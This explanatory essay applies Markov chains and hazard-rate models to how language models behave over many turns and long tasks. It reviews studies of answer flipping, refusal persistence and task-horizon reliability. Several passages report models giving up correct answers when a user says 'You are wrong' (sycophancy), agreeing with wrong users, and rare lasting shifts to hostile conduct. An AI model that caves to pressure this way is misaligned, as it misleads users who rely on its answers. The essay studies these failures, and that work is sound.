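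In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the next token it began to write "Mia Sara", an actress born on the same day in a different year, and from then on nearly all continuations gave her as the answer. Bigelow and colleagues call such a point a forking token. Some forks were much less obvious. In a mathematics problem, the likely answer changed when the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

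They estimated what Markov chain theory calls an absorption probability. Each final answer is an absorbing state, and the chance of reaching it changes as the text grows until it finishes at 0 or 1. If the model samples at temperature 1, this chance is a martingale. Its changes from one token to the next are then uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the outcome, which is h(1 − h) if the chance starts at h. For an answer that starts at 40%, the total is 0.24. That total could come from a single large jump or from a hundred tokens that each move the chance by about 5 percentage points. The forking hypothesis is that a few tokens account for most of it.

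The share of questions with at least one sudden change depended heavily on the task. It was 63% for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for general exam questions, 27% for school mathematics, 7% for short stories and zero for a simple puzzle about coins. Many changes came in the middle of the answer or near its end, so the prompt often left the outcome open until quite late.

With only 30 samples per alternative, chance alone can make neighbouring tokens look different. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore took many more samples, up to 1,000 per alternative on some questions, using two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 exam questions. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches in which the distribution of answers was flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes between them. The remaining noise shrank roughly as one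 over the square root of the number of samples, as expected from sampling alone. Most tokens therefore make almost no difference to the answer, but 21 questions had changes of at least 20 percentage points at a single step.

These forks have permanent effects partly because the text ends soon afterwards. The continuations in *Forking Fast* were at most 400 tokens long for one model and 1,536 for the other, and neither model could revise its answer after giving it. In a longer conversation, a user might point out that Mia Sara was born in 1967, and the two branches could then converge. One could test this by restarting many conversations from each side of a fork and measuring whether the difference between the two groups shrinks over the following turns.

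## Simple chains fitted to real dialogues

Restarting a conversation hundreds of times shows how likely each ending is from one particular text. To estimate where conversations generally lead, researchers often replace the text of each reply in a set of transcripts with one of a few labels for the model's behaviour, such as refusal or answer. They then count the transitions from each label to the next. Dividing each count by the total for its starting label gives a transition matrix small enough to solve by hand. The long-run behaviour can then be calculated as it was for the four-state conversation in the first section.

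### When labels are enough

The labels form a Markov chain from every starting state if the grouping is lumpable, meaning that any two states with the same label have the same total probability of moving to each label.

The four-state conversation chain is lumpable if we merge "finished" and "stuck" into one label, "ended", because a conversation in either state stays there forever. It is not lumpable if we merge "normal" and "strained" into "under way", because a normal conversation has a 5% chance of finishing on the next turn and a strained one has none.

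Counting transitions produces estimates even when one label covers conversations that behave differently, and those estimates can be right on average but badly wrong for a particular conversation. Suppose someone labels both normal and strained conversations "under way". A conversation that starts normal lasts 18 turns on average, so they would count one ending per 18 turns and estimate a 5.6% chance of ending on each turn. This chain correctly predicts that about 36% of conversations continue past turn 18, that nearly 6% continue past turn 50, and that 20% end stuck. But it also gives a currently strained conversation a 20% chance of ending stuck, when the real chance is 40%.

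Researchers can't check lumpability directly for a real model, because the condition applies to every text that could have a given label. They can only look for signs that it fails.

### Stationary accuracy

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) labelled each answer correct or incorrect. They gave models 2,985 multiple-choice mathematics problems. After each first answer they sent the same follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", without adding information.

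Write p_TF for the chance that an incorrect answer follows a correct one, and p_FT for the reverse. As in the earlier example of good and bad conduct, these two rates determine the long-run share of correct answers, which He and colleagues call the stationary accuracy:

p_FT / (p_TF + p_FT).

Here are their results on the mathematics problems, with the last column worked out from the declines they report:

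| Model | Follow-up | First turn | Lowest in ten turns | Stationary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Think again | 40.7% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| | Are you sure? | 41.4% | 36.4% | 25.8% |
| | You are wrong | 41.0% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Think again | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| | Are you sure? | 31.6% | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| | You are wrong | 31.5% | 19.1% | 21.8% |

The follow-ups seem to cause the decline. When He and colleagues repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini nine times without follow-ups, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points.

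In four of the six rows, accuracy had already dipped below its stationary value within ten turns, so the chain adds little to what the experiment showed. The largest decline in the table, for Gemini under "Are you sure?", is instead mostly a forecast, because the predicted long-run accuracy of 25.8% is more than ten points below anything observed. Accuracy was still at least 36.4% after nine follow-ups, so if the fitted chain is right, the gap to the stationary value shrinks by at most about 4% per turn. At that rate, accuracy would take at least 64 follow-ups to come within one point of the stationary value.

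To test the chain, they estimated the two rates on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. Under "Think again", the prediction for turn 10 was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and by 3.76 points for Gemini. With about 600 test questions, chance alone moves a measured accuracy of 30% by roughly two points, and the study has no error bars, so the difference between the two errors means little. They also estimated the rates from the same ten turns they then predicted, so only the questions were new. Using the other questions' accuracy at turn 10 as the prediction might have worked just as well.

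A model can have a stationary accuracy above its initial accuracy even if it switches answers at random, so a high value isn't evidence of careful reconsideration. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points over the follow-ups. He et al. suggest that it may have been switching answers at random. A model that picks randomly among five options on every turn has p_FT = 0.2 and p_TF = 0.8, which gives a stationary accuracy of 20%, double GPT-4.1-nano's initial accuracy.

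These are small models from 2024 and 2025. In a variant with reworded questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a fitted long-run loss of about 35 points on mathematics when the user kept insisting it was wrong. The larger GPT-4o had a fitted long-run loss of about 6 points on general knowledge.

### Questions of different difficulty

The model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed script of follow-ups, so each question has only one possible sequence of ten answers, apart from small computing variations. The probabilities in the fitted chain therefore describe differences between questions. A p_TF of 5% could mean that every correct answer is slightly prone to becoming incorrect, or that most stay correct throughout and a few become incorrect immediately.

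Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Every correct answer is then followed by a correct one, and every incorrect answer by an incorrect one. The fitted chain never changes state, so the first answer appears to determine all later ones, even though earlier answers have no effect on later ones.

The same thing happens in a milder form if the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, independently on each turn. Given one correct answer, the question is probably an easy one, and the chance that the next answer is correct is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. That holds for every later turn, whereas the fitted chain treats each turn as a fresh chance to drift away. The figures in the next two tables are calculations for invented models:

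| Turns after a correct answer | Real chance of a correct answer | Fitted chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 70% |
| 5 | 82% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 51% |

So the fitted chain overstates the effect of history by attributing persistence from the questions to it, yet wrongly predicts that this persistence will fade. Average accuracy doesn't reveal either error, because it is 50% on every turn both in reality and in the chain.

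The standard chain assumes that everyone in a population has the same transition probabilities, a problem statisticians have long known about. *A mover-stayer model with time-dependent stayer fraction* (2025) traces the usual alternative to Blumen, Kogan and McCarthy, who in 1955 divided a population into "movers" and "stayers". *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) describes the general difficulty, familiar to economists, as "separating heterogeneity from state dependence".

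Stayers can also ruin a long-run forecast. Suppose that a model always gets 40% of the questions right and 40% wrong. It gets the remaining 20% right at first, then loses a correct answer to one of these with probability 0.2 per turn and recovers it with probability 0.1. A single chain fitted to all the answers over ten turns has p_TF = 0.044 and p_FT = 0.018, and compares with the truth as follows:

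| Turn | Real accuracy | Fitted chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 51% | 54% |
| 10 | 47% | 46% |
| 100 | 47% | 29% |

The fitted chain is off by at most about three points over the ten turns it was fitted to, no worse than the published error for Gemini. Its long-run forecast is off by 18 points because, in the chain, secure correct answers decay along with the fragile ones.

Something like this could explain Gemini's results under "Are you sure?", where accuracy stayed above 36% while the chain predicted 26%. Gemini seldom changed its answers under this prompt. The mean squared error of the chain's forecasts for single answers was 0.023, compared with about 0.24 for a forecast that gives every answer the same average chance of being correct. That fits a large group of stayers, but it would also fit a population in which every answer has a small chance of changing. He and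 colleagues do not control for question difficulty, and ten turns are too few to distinguish the two explanations, though continuing to turn 60 would be enough.

### Do old habits die hard?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues fitted two-state chains to something closer to a conversation, in which each turn brings a new question. They tested whether showing a behaviour on one turn makes it more likely on the next. The behaviours were hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong or failing to reassure one who is right). They used two datasets for each behaviour and three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns with greedy decoding.

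The trace of the transition matrix measures persistence. It is the chance that a behaviour present in one turn recurs in the next, plus the chance that an absent behaviour stays absent. If the last turn does not affect the next, the two rows of the matrix are identical and the trace is 1. If the state never changes, the trace is 2. The average trace was 1.31, and refusal had the highest values, at 1.57 and 1.59.

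The second eigenvalue of a two-state chain is its trace minus 1, or about 0.58 for refusal. If one conversation has just had a refusal and another has not, their chances of a refusal n turns later differ by 0.58 to the power n, which is 7% after five turns and 0.4% after ten. At the average trace of 1.31, the difference is below 1% after four turns. In one refusal dataset, the models left the refusing state on 10% of turns, so a run of refusals lasted ten replies on average. These chains are ergodic, and the effect of the starting state fades quickly, which is consistent with the paper's plot of mixing times.

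The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that conversational history "geometrically traps" language models. The phrase refers to the network's internal activity. Simhi and colleagues averaged this activity at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Much of this correlation comes from differences between the three behaviours, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both.

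Another result shows that a large angle isn't enough to trap a model in one state. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones no longer shared a topic, persistence almost disappeared, with an average trace of 1.06, but the angles hardly changed. For refusals by Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, the angle was 67 degrees before shuffling and 69 after.

#### The order of the questions

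Simhi and colleagues take the effect of shuffling to mean that history influences a model only while the conversation stays coherent, but the way they ordered the questions could also explain it. They built their coherent conversations by starting from a random question and repeatedly moving to the most similar one left, and similar questions tend to get similar treatment. If one request for help with a crime follows another, the model may refuse both because of their content. A model with no memory would have a trace near 1.57 if the questions it refuses were bunched together in the list to the same degree, and shuffling the list would bring its trace back to 1.

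The best control in the paper holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool from 5,000 questions to 200, so that the same question came up in several conversations. They then compared Llama's answers to a question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. Adding up the probabilities they report gives the traces in the last column:

| Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
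| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The first two columns are averages over three models, so the comparison is rough. Still, refusal loses most of its apparent persistence when the question is the same, and at least one of its two datasets has almost none left, while sycophancy keeps much more. The order of the questions probably explains much of why refusal ranked first.

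History does matter for some questions. Under greedy decoding, apart from small computing variations, a model answers the same question differently in two conversations only because the rest of the context differs. Llama gave mixed responses to between 8% and 33% of repeated questions, depending on the dataset and the ordering, and to between 8% and 17% in the refusal datasets. Most repeated questions therefore got the same treatment whatever came before them, although there was little chance of seeing a difference when a question came up only twice.

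Even the fixed-question control can't show that the previous *reply* was responsible. A question that follows a refusal also follows the request that the model refused, and that request may itself make the model more cautious. Separating the two effects requires changing the reply while keeping the request the same.

Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though not on refusal. The models' traces were between 0.99 and 1.14, except when the user doubted a right answer, where they rose to 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude. The paper reports no fixed-question control for either model.

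#### Longer memories

They also tested whether one turn of memory is enough, by comparing the chance of a behaviour after k consecutive turns that showed it with the chance after k − 1 such turns preceded by one that didn't. The difference was largest for k = 1 and much smaller, but still positive, for k = 2 and k = 3. So the label of the last turn isn't a sufficient state. They conclude that earlier turns also influence the model.

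But this pattern can arise even when earlier responses don't influence later ones. In the invented model above, where half the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have 10%, the three differences are 64, 39 and 8 percentage points, because each extra correct answer is further evidence that the question is easy. Similarly, three refusals in a row are stronger evidence than one that the list has reached a cluster of requests that the model would refuse anyway.

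### Testing a fitted chain

A test of order can show that a chain is inadequate, but not why. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* makes the same point about a related test. If each question has its own fixed chance of a correct answer and the answers are independent, then their order carries no information, and right-right-wrong-wrong is as common as right-wrong-right-wrong. When the data contradict this, the cause might be an effect of earlier answers, some other correlation over time, or a change in the chances themselves. The decline in accuracy that He and colleagues report already rules out fixed chances. It doesn't show that a wrong answer makes later ones more likely, since nine messages reading "You are wrong" might lower a model's accuracy whatever it has replied.

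*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) has the most systematic checks for software agents. Its program sorts the steps of an agent's run into clusters, counts the transitions between them, and adds two absorbing states, success and failure. It then checks whether a chain with two steps of memory would fit better, after a penalty for its extra parameters, and whether the fitted chain reproduces the distribution of times to success. In a controlled simulation study of seven agent frameworks, the chain fitted to half the runs predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage points. The paper leaves real runs on the standard benchmarks to future work, so this result shows that the method can recover a chain under controlled conditions, but not that agents behave like one.

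Its counting rule also adds one to every transition count to avoid zeros, which gives every cluster an exit, even one in which the agent is really stuck. With five clusters, for example, an agent that has spent 100 steps in one of them without ever succeeding or failing from there is still given a 2/107 chance, or about 2% per step, of finishing from it. Without the adjustment, a cluster that no run left would look strictly absorbing, even though after n visits with no exit the data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a chance of leaving of up to about 3/n per visit.

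A harder test is to predict turns later than those used for the fit. The chains that Geng and colleagues fitted to their 500-round rephrasing runs failed this test for sentence frequencies, as the previous section described, but did better on return times. In an ergodic chain, a state's return time, meaning the average time between visits to it, is one divided by its stationary probability. The return times predicted by the fitted chains correlated at 0.53 to 0.73 with those observed in the second half of each run.

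Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, predicted five rounds of self-correction from a single round. Their formula is that of He and colleagues in different notation, and the predicted curves were close to the measured ones across eight models. In each round, the model was given only its latest answer, so for a given question that answer is a sufficient state. The label "incorrect" may not be a sufficient state, because a model might recover from some wrong answers more easily than from others. A yes-or-no question with a one-word reply has only one wrong answer, so the label determines the answer.

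They also planted correct or incorrect first answers so that accuracy began at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Llama 3 8B ended at the same accuracy every time. Such a test can separate the effect of earlier answers from the effect of question difficulty. Suppose a model always answered half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. A chain fitted to the model's own answers would predict that accuracy planted at 0% stays at 0%, but the real accuracy would return to 50% after one round. The planted answers therefore had no lasting effect on Llama 3 8B's average accuracy, but the rates may still differ between questions, since each question could be settling at its own level.

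An ordinary dialogue keeps its whole history in the context, and the simplest intervention is to remove it. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked chatbots the same series of questions in one continuous session and in a fresh chat for each question, then counted recurring themes in how the models described themselves. History had little effect on the overall score (a standardised difference of 0.13, which could easily be chance), but the effect varied widely between models. The themes became more frequent over a continuous session and less frequent across fresh chats, though fresh chats still produced 75% as many as continuous sessions. The same control would suit *Old Habits Die Hard*. Asking its similar questions in the same order but in separate chats would give the trace that order alone produces, and any excess in the continuous conversations would be due to history.

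Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, edited the conversation history instead. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and 627 tasks, such as writing code or querying a database, in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit. After each conversation, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the replies also shortens the text, so for 264 conversations they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so the shorter text doesn't explain the improvement.

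A small average effect can hide large effects from individual replies. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. Part of this is luck, since each conversation had about six chances to improve and the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. But for some of Qwen3-14B's conversations, they also ran unedited reruns, and the edited versions still did better on average. A chain with one fixed rate for all replies would miss that a few replies matter a lot and most don't matter at all.

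The user's messages came from a recording, so the experiment leaves out one way a reply can affect the rest of the dialogue, which is by changing what the user writes next.

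## Predicting long runs from short tests

A recorded conversation doesn't show what would have happened if it had continued, so forecasting a longer run requires an assumption about the later turns. The usual simplification is to treat failure as an absorbing state and estimate how long a run stays out of it.

The hazard rate at step n, written h_n, is the probability of failing at that step given no failure so far. The chance of getting through n steps is

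(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × ... × (1 − h_n).

For any process, the probability that a run avoids absorption for n steps is exactly the product of the conditional probabilities of avoiding it at each step, given that the run has avoided it so far. A short test estimates the first few of these factors, and the forecast for a longer run depends on assumptions about the rest.

### Errors that compound

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the simplest assumption to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. On his slide, reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors". If e is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong by about 70 tokens, and if e is 0.1%,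 by about 700.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the argument's algebra but lists three premises that can be disputed: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a text that has gone wrong stays wrong.

If every hazard is at least e, the chance of success after n tokens is at most (1 − e)^n, even when errors depend on one another. But the formula can greatly underestimate success when e is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model never errs on half its tasks and errs on 2% of tokens in the other half. The average error rate is 1%, which predicts that under 1% of answers are still correct after 500 tokens, but the true figure is about 50%.

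Real agents look somewhat like this. METR, which tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

A constant rate is also doubtful. In the restarting experiments described earlier, most tokens hardly changed the final answer, while a few changed it sharply.

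The prediction depends most on the premise that errors are permanent, which fits modern models badly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in agents' abilities mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If a model goes wrong on 1% of steps but has a 50% chance of correcting itself on each later step, it is wrong about 2% of the time in the long run, whereas with permanent errors it would be certain to fail eventually.

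In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Qwen3-8B got a 24-step arithmetic problem entirely right in 87% of runs. In a similar experiment with different sampling settings, it wrote 144 tokens per step, or about 3,500 in all. If every wrong token were fatal, the per-token error rate e would have to be about 0.004%. If e were 0.1%, only 3% of runs would have succeeded. Either fatal tokens are very rare or the model repairs many of its errors, and we can't determine which from the success rate alone.

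### The half-life of an agent

The same formula is more plausible for whole tasks. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This would follow if a task were a long series of subtasks, each with the same chance of ruining the whole. If so, the agent's success rate decays exponentially with task length, and doubling the length squares the chance of success.

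METR's time horizon supplies the half-life. The 50% horizon, T50, is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Under constant hazard, the horizon for any other success rate p is

T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

This gives an 80% horizon that is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged the difference between the two ratios to be within the margin of error.

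Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with an even chance of completing a 27-hour task would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of up to a little over two minutes.

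These times measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR points out that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A half-life of 27 hours therefore can't be converted into a number of conversation turns.

### Whether measured success follows the curve

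In February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. Most were around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

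METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic, with success 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β). Here is what each would imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. These are calculations, with k set to 0.6 and β chosen so that the last two curves agree at 80% as well:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 10% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 90 hours |
| Weibull | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 200 hours |
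| Log-logistic | 4.1 hours | 3.1 minutes | 540 hours |

If the Weibull is right, 23 minutes is far too optimistic. Curves that agree where data are plentiful can differ greatly elsewhere. For the fits to METR's data, Ord's 99% horizon under the Weibull is one twentieth of that under the log-logistic. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before considering the data. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

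METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If scoring errors made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

METR's data also look odd in the range that matters for the 23-minute figure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI grows with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly grew between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas a constant hazard per minute would give a 30-minute task 15 times the accumulated risk of a 2-minute task.

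The 50% horizons are uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the older test suite had so few long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the 23-minute figure could be anywhere from 10 to 54 minutes, even if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

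Benchmark tasks are also neater than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. For matched models, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different index of capability. Impossible tasks would also matter, because a model has no 80% horizon if more than a fifth of the jobs people give it can't be done as stated.

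### Whether the hazard changes within a task

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can mislead here, as it did with the fitted chains, by making a success curve flatten out on longer tasks even if the agent gets no safer as it works. If half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per hour and the other half 1%, the average hazard among the tasks still running falls from 5.5% per hour at the start to 1.9% by 24 hours, because most of the hard tasks have failed by then.

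Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a success curve alone can't rule it out. Any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks whose hazards rise.

Running each short task twice helps predict success on longer tasks. If a task has a constant hazard z, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), which is also the probability that one run of length 2t succeeds. This equality still holds after averaging over tasks, provided the mix of hazards is the same at every length. So under constant hazard, the rate at which both runs of a one-hour task succeed should equal the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks. If hazards rise within tasks, it will instead equal the single-run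 success rate on tasks shorter than two hours.

Zhao applied the test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the strongest models, many results suggested a rising hazard. Comparisons of runs made at different times suggested this for all five such models in the older data and three of five in the newer data. The result is fragile, because it held for none of ten when the newer data included only tasks that people had been timed on.

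The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. End-of-task results can't check this, so Zhao built tasks in which every step has a known answer. A model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step multiplies the last result by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. A 24-step task is exactly the first half of a 48-step one. There were 100 such pairs, with eight runs at each length:

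| Model | Steps scored | Effect of doubling the task on the share of runs with those steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | First 24 | From 87.1% to 71.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | First 48 | Down 31.5 percentage points |

The models did worse on identical steps when more steps followed. On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the lists accounted for about half of it.

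The hazard also rose within long runs. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of completing all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than the chance that two runs would both complete the first 24. If the hazard on each task were constant, these chances would be equal. Extrapolating from the error rate in the short version would have underestimated the risk, because the early steps were harder in the long version and the later steps were harder still. These results show that a short test can understate the risk, but they come from artificial tasks on two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software work.

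A model's own mistakes can also raise the hazard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge for a long task, so they only had to execute it. The models were more likely to err when the context contained their earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reason before answering were less affected. Both of Zhao's models reasoned before answering, so reasoning may reduce the effect of earlier errors on the hazard without removing the effect of a longer task.

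Self-conditioning is easy to miss. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 10% afterward. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of a flawless run, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but it makes 4.3 errors on average instead of 1. The difference doesn't show up in a benchmark that fails a run at the first mistake, but someone who keeps the agent running after a mistake will notice it.

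The direct way to find out how hazard changes is to record when each run fails. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents in episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event of interest is an agent's first "claim", which ends its part in the episode. The model is

ln(h_t / (1 − h_t)) = α_t + effects of the experimental conditions.

Each step has its own α_t, so the estimated hazard can rise or fall depending on the data. Runs without a claim by step 20 count as unfinished rather than safe. But there is no α for step 21, so a forecast for step 200 needs another source for the hazard's shape after step 20.

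### When success is absorbing

If a program checks each attempt and accepts only valid work, mistakes cause delays but don't undo completed work. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) analyse a language model that works with a formal verifier, software that checks mathematically whether a program meets its specification. The work passes through four stages: writing code, compiling it, finding properties that hold throughout a loop, and proving the result. Each attempt completes the current stage with probability δ; otherwise the work stays at that stage.

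A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or 40 attempts when δ = 0.1. The average is a poor time limit, because 42% of runs would still be going after 40 attempts, compared with fewer than 1% after 100.

The theorem is correct under its assumptions, which are strong. The chance of success has to be the same at every stage and on every attempt, attempts have to be independent, and the work can never return to an earlier stage. (If δ is only a lower limit on the chance of success at each attempt, 4/δ is an upper limit on the average.) Dantas and colleagues report that the theory matched more than 90,000 simulated trials, all of which reached verification. Each trial added up four random waiting times drawn from the assumed distribution. The trials confirm only the arithmetic, because they didn't involve a language model.

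A model that keeps proposing the same failed repair violates the assumptions. If its chance of success shrinks fast enough with each failure, it may never finish, for the same reason that some runs never leave a loop. Predictions can also fail when tasks vary in difficulty. If a model can't solve a third of its tasks, δ is zero for those, and an average over the others won't predict how long it should keep trying.

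The checker must also be sound. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability δ, and that a single-stage checker wrongly accepts a bad attempt with probability f. Both outcomes are absorbing, and the chance of ending in the wrong one is f/(f + δ). With f = 0.1%, this chance is 1% when δ is 10%, 9% when δ is 1%, and 100% when δ is zero. Retrying until something passes is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model can't do. METR looks for such cases by flagging suspicious successes and having people review them. A formal proof makes f very small, but it shows only that the program meets the specification, which may not be what the user wanted.

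### What a clean record permits

A lasting change in conduct, such as a polite assistant turning hostile for the rest of a session, may be too rare to appear in any test. The limit of about 3/n from the section on fitted chains applies here too. If each of n independent sessions has a probability p of such a change, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

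A higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit at 95% confidence.

After 1,000 clean sessions the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 changed sessions in a million. After a million clean sessions it is still three in a million. To be 95% confident that the chance of any change in a million sessions is at most 5%, a developer would need about 58 million clean sessions.

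The bound is weaker when test sessions are related. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 10 prompts with 100 runs each. If the prompt entirely determines whether the change happens, the developer has only 10 independent observations, and the bound rises to 26%. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The bound also doubles if the detector catches only half of the changes.

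Session length matters even more. If the 1,000 clean sessions lasted 20 turns each, they contain 20,000 clean turns, and a constant hazard would have an upper limit of 0.015% per turn. At that limit, a session of 1,000 turns would still have a 14% chance of a lasting change. If the hazard is not constant, the test gives no upper limit for turns after the 20th. For example, it would never detect a change that happens only after the context window has filled up.

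### Resets and many sessions

A lasting change that is possible at every step is certain to happen eventually only if its probability at each step doesn't shrink too fast (see the section on near-absorbing states). This condition applies to a single endless run, but real sessions end, and each new session starts again at the hazard of turn 1.

Here is the chance of at least one lasting change over 1,000 turns, for three invented hazards:

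| Hazard at turn n | One session of 1,000 turns | Fifty sessions of 20 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling: 0.01/n² | 1.6% | 55% |
| Constant: 0.0001 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Rising: n/1,000,000 | 39% | 1% |

With the falling hazard, an endless session has less than a 2% chance of ever changing, but an endless series of new sessions is certain to produce a change, because each one adds the same amount to the summed hazard. Frequent resets therefore reduce the risk of a change when the hazard rises during a session and increase it when the hazard falls.

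Resets also limit how long a change lasts. With the constant hazard, both columns show 9.5%, but the single long session averages 48 turns of bad conduct, while the fifty short ones average about one turn in total. This benefit disappears if memory files carry the change into the next session.

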